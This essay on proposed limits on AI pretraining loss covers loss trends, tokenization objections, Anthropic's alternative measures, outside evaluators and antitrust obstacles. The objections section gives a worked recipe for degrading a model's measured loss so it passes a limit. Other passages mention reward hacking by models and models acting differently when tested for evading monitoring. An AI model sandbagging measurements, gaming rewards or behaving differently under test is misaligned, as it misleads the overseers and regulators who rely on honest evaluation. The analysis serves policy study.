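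Without a milestone, the pause would never end, because a company's best loss won't go back up. But deciding whether a monitoring method is good enough is harder than measuring a loss. In a LessWrong comment, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, a limit kept in good faith could last for years, and companies would have a strong reason to accept a weak milestone.

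### How fast the loss is falling

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded one other model, which was internal.

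The change has a large effect on lead time.

| Fall in loss | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27 months | just under 4 months |
| 0.06 (from 0.76 to 0.70) | 33 months | about 4½ months |
| 0.08 (from 0.76 to 0.68) | 44 months | about 6 months |

A developer that complies with a limit stops there, so the limit preserves the remaining lead time. The faster rate mainly shortens the time companies have to agree on a limit. Suppose companies need a year to negotiate and prepare, and want to finish before the loss reaches 0.70. At the old rate, they could start when the loss was 0.72. At the new rate, they would have to start at about 0.86, and OpenAI has already gone below 0.8.

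The new rate may not last. Only some of the 13 models came out after the break, so the steeper line rests on a few measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from using more of it.

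Companies can agree on a limit before they settle this. If the loss goes back to falling slowly, a company now at 0.76 wouldn't reach a limit of 0.70 for almost three years, so the agreement would restrict very little in the meantime. If the fast rate continues, the company would reach the limit within months.

### Objections to a limit on loss

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose one company splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens and another splits it into 1,800, and both models predict the whole text equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. The first company's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 0.65, so a limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second company but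 not the first.

Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that correcting for tokens was easy. In the example, dividing by the number of words instead of tokens gives both companies 1.17. But Davidmanheim objects that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair to them. Even after the correction, companies' losses aren't comparable, because they measure them on different texts. Somebody would have to test every company's models on the same text and keep it secret so that it didn't end up in anyone's training data.

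A company could also raise its model's measured loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A smaller change would be enough in practice. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.68 and makes it assign one token in every hundred a twentieth of the proper probability. This adds about 3 to the loss on those tokens and 0.03 to the average, which puts the model at 0.71, on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70.

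Stein-Perlman thinks such tricks would be easy and would hardly affect the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging results on a known text is simple, but thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures. Both can be right, since a secret test text would prevent the crudest tricks, but a company could still make its model worse at predicting text in general and undo the change after the test.

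A limit on finished models also doesn't stop companies from improving their training methods. Suppose every company waits at 0.70 for two years while its researchers improve them. Once the companies reach the milestone, the next models might go straight to 0.60. Pachocki's successive limits would partly deal with this, since the next limit would apply as soon as the companies crossed the first.

Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use or make them wait before deploying new models. Computing power has the advantage of depending on chips and buildings, which are hard to hide. But a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after three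 years a fixed limit would allow results that originally required eight times that limit.

The largest gap in Pachocki's proposal is that nobody has chosen the first limit. His window is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, so a cautious limit would have to be above it. According to The Rupture Brief, he has since told MIT Technology Review that developers need to settle on a stopping point. Until they choose a number, no company can break the rule or be shown to have kept it. A perplexity of exactly 2 (a loss of 0.693) falls inside the window and would be easy to remember, but nothing suggests that danger starts there, and the number would change if OpenAI split its text differently.

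### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss curve. Like OpenAI, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the losses themselves. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He wants to avoid *recursive self-improvement* (AI building better AI) without human oversight. He thinks a loss-based limit has three drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to address.

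Loss does not measure anything a model gains after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists examples comparing loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
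| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the two stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting their losses for differences in tokens. Among models with the same loss, scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. On these figures, about 52% of the progress would continue under a limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

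Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might still be worthwhile. The estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would probably put more money and people into later training, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up. He is also unsure whether results from open models apply to the leading companies' models, which aren't public.

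The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies can change the figure through choices about how they train or test a model, even without cheating. The third is the shift towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained this way sometimes learn to game their rewards, as one of Anthropic's did in February. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises this incentive, and suggests tracking AI's share of the labour that goes into new models, along with any improvement in people's ability to monitor AI.

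Kaplan's warning and draganover's evidence have opposite implications for limiting pretraining. Better pretraining lets models do more without visible reasoning, so limiting it would help preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. But the same limit would push companies towards a kind of training that can teach models to cheat. We don't know which effect is larger, which is one reason to combine a limit on loss with limits on what happens after pretraining. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for this combination.

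As an alternative, Kaplan proposes using several measures together:

- a model's overall capability
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He also proposes sharing data on such measures with OpenAI and other companies, and having outside evaluators work inside the companies. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but hadn't named a concrete measure. Kaplan's reply partly answers that complaint.

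Kaplan's measures are closer to the dangers that worry him, but they can't be measured as precisely as loss. According to Kahn, METR thought AI might have made research at Anthropic anywhere from 30% faster to three times as fast. If developers had agreed to stop when AI doubled the pace of research, that estimate couldn't have settled whether Anthropic had to stop. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested for its ability to evade monitoring. Loss could be the best measure for deciding when to look closely, and developers could then use Kaplan's measures to decide what to do. To combine several measures into one trigger, developers would also have to agree on a threshold for each and on what happens if only some are crossed.

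### Who would check

Companies can't rely on each other's loss figures without verification. Outsiders can't calculate the loss from a finished product, because later training changes the model. They need the version from before that training, which companies usually keep secret, and assurance that the company has no better one it hasn't disclosed. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's November essays provides for outside checks. In one of them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A rival deciding whether to match such a pause would have to rely on their statement.

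Amodei's solution is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In his November essay, Amodei says that work with embedded evaluators has begun.

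An early test had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence. Kahn adds that Anthropic didn't let METR compare the computing power it used to improve capabilities with what it used for safety research, although Anthropic itself had proposed this split as one of the measures to track.

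Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is reasonable, and Pachocki had a similar worry about publishing the losses of OpenAI's models. But a shared trigger requires less disclosure than a full report. Evaluators could run a secret text through each company's models and announce only whether any model had crossed the limit. This would not reveal to rivals how the models were built. The companies would have to trust the evaluators, who would therefore need to be independent of all of them and free to report a crossing that a company would rather hide.

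### Competition law

Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing on shared triggers, even if they trust one another. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to hold back better products could count as one. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

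Companies run less legal risk if each decides separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits that companies could adopt individually. But a promise to pause only if others do is less clearly a separate decision, because it resembles an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a publisher of advertising inserts that had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The conditional promise that works best in the payoff table may therefore be the hardest to make lawfully.

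Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already brings companies together on safety. Altman said they had agreed under it to set standards and best practices, which he thought could include the use of perplexity. A common standard for measuring loss is easier to defend than an agreement to stop at a particular loss, because companies often develop technical standards together. Congress could go further and exempt safety agreements from competition law, or impose the limit itself so that companies wouldn't need an agreement. Rivals are allowed to lobby together for such a law even if it would restrict competition between them.

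Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could also bind companies that would welcome a rival's pause, but an American law wouldn't bind developers in China. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other of an accident, but they would need some way to monitor each other's companies to check compliance with a limit on training.
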